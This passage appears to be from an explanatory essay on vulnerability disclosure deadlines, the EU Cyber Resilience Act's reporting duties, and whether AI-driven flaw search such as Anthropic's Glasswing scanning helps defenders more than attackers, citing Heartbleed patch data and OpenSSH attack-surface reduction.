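Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to repair it before publishing the details. Publication usually follows after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring a report, and the delay after a patch gives users time to install it. Anthropic may shorten the delay if publication would help defenders against ongoing attacks, or extend it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

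Disclosure deadlines suit a small number of confirmed reports. If thousands of deadlines expired before maintainers could act, publication would give attackers a list of unpatched flaws. Anthropic therefore sets no 90-day deadline for unreviewed findings from its scanning service unless it later validates them. As a result, a serious flaw reported among many trivial ones may remain unpatched indefinitely.

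cURL has gone in the other direction. Stenberg posted all 45 reports publicly so that anyone could help to assess and repair them. This is reasonable for flaws that would hardly help an attacker, but it relies on someone recognising the exceptions before posting.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such a vulnerability and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026 and most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

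Discovering a vulnerability doesn't trigger this duty unless someone exploits it, so the duty would apply to very few of the Glasswing findings. The Act also doesn't cover volunteers who publish software without any commercial activity. It may help authorities learn about attacks sooner, but it doesn't give maintainers more time to write patches.

### Who gains from cheaper search

Defenders have some clear advantages. They can search their software before releasing it, they know what it is supposed to do, and a single patch protects everyone who installs it. The exponential cost law also implies that if they have already removed the easy flaws, an attacker with the same tool may need far more computing to find the next one.

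An attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws and an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each. He finds at least one 88 per cent of the time. If the defenders repair 15, he still succeeds 41 per cent of the time, so removing three-quarters of the flaws roughly halves his chances. The defenders do better if they and the attacker tend to find the same flaws, as they probably would if both searched with similar models.

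An attacker can also find a flaw by studying its patch. He compares the old and new versions of the software, sees which lines changed and works out what was wrong. He can then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. With open-source software the changed lines are public, so withholding the written report gives limited protection. Anthropic acknowledges that models like Mythos Preview make the period between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous, because they reduce the time and cost of building an exploit.

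Attackers began exploiting Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, less than 24 hours after it became public. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), by Durumeric and colleagues, reports no evidence of earlier attacks in the network traffic they examined. Two days after the announcement, about 11 per cent of the encrypted websites among the world's million most popular were still vulnerable, and about 3 per cent were still vulnerable nearly two months later. Few flaws get as much publicity as Heartbleed did, so users probably install most patches more slowly.

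So far there is little sign of attackers using the Glasswing findings. VulnCheck identified 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. Perhaps most of the flaws are of little use to attackers, or disclosure worked and users installed the patches in time. The count excludes the thousands of findings that remain private, and some attacks go unnoticed.

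Automated search will probably help defenders of well-maintained software and hurt people who depend on software that nobody updates. Mozilla has the staff to repair flaws and can update Firefox on most users' computers automatically. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that providers of critical infrastructure find patching especially difficult, and that it is unclear how much organisations with fewer resources will benefit. If a hospital can't switch off a machine to install a patch, the machine stays vulnerable, while attackers can study the patch from the day it is released.

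Defenders can also reduce their exposure to flaws they haven't found. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Anthropic used Claude to search 25 open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach but didn't need to. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, someone who hadn't logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. The developers closed off that access in version 10.6, so an attacker who hasn't logged in can no longer use any flaw in those lines, including flaws nobody has found. This doesn't work for code that has to accept input from everyone, such as the part that checks passwords.
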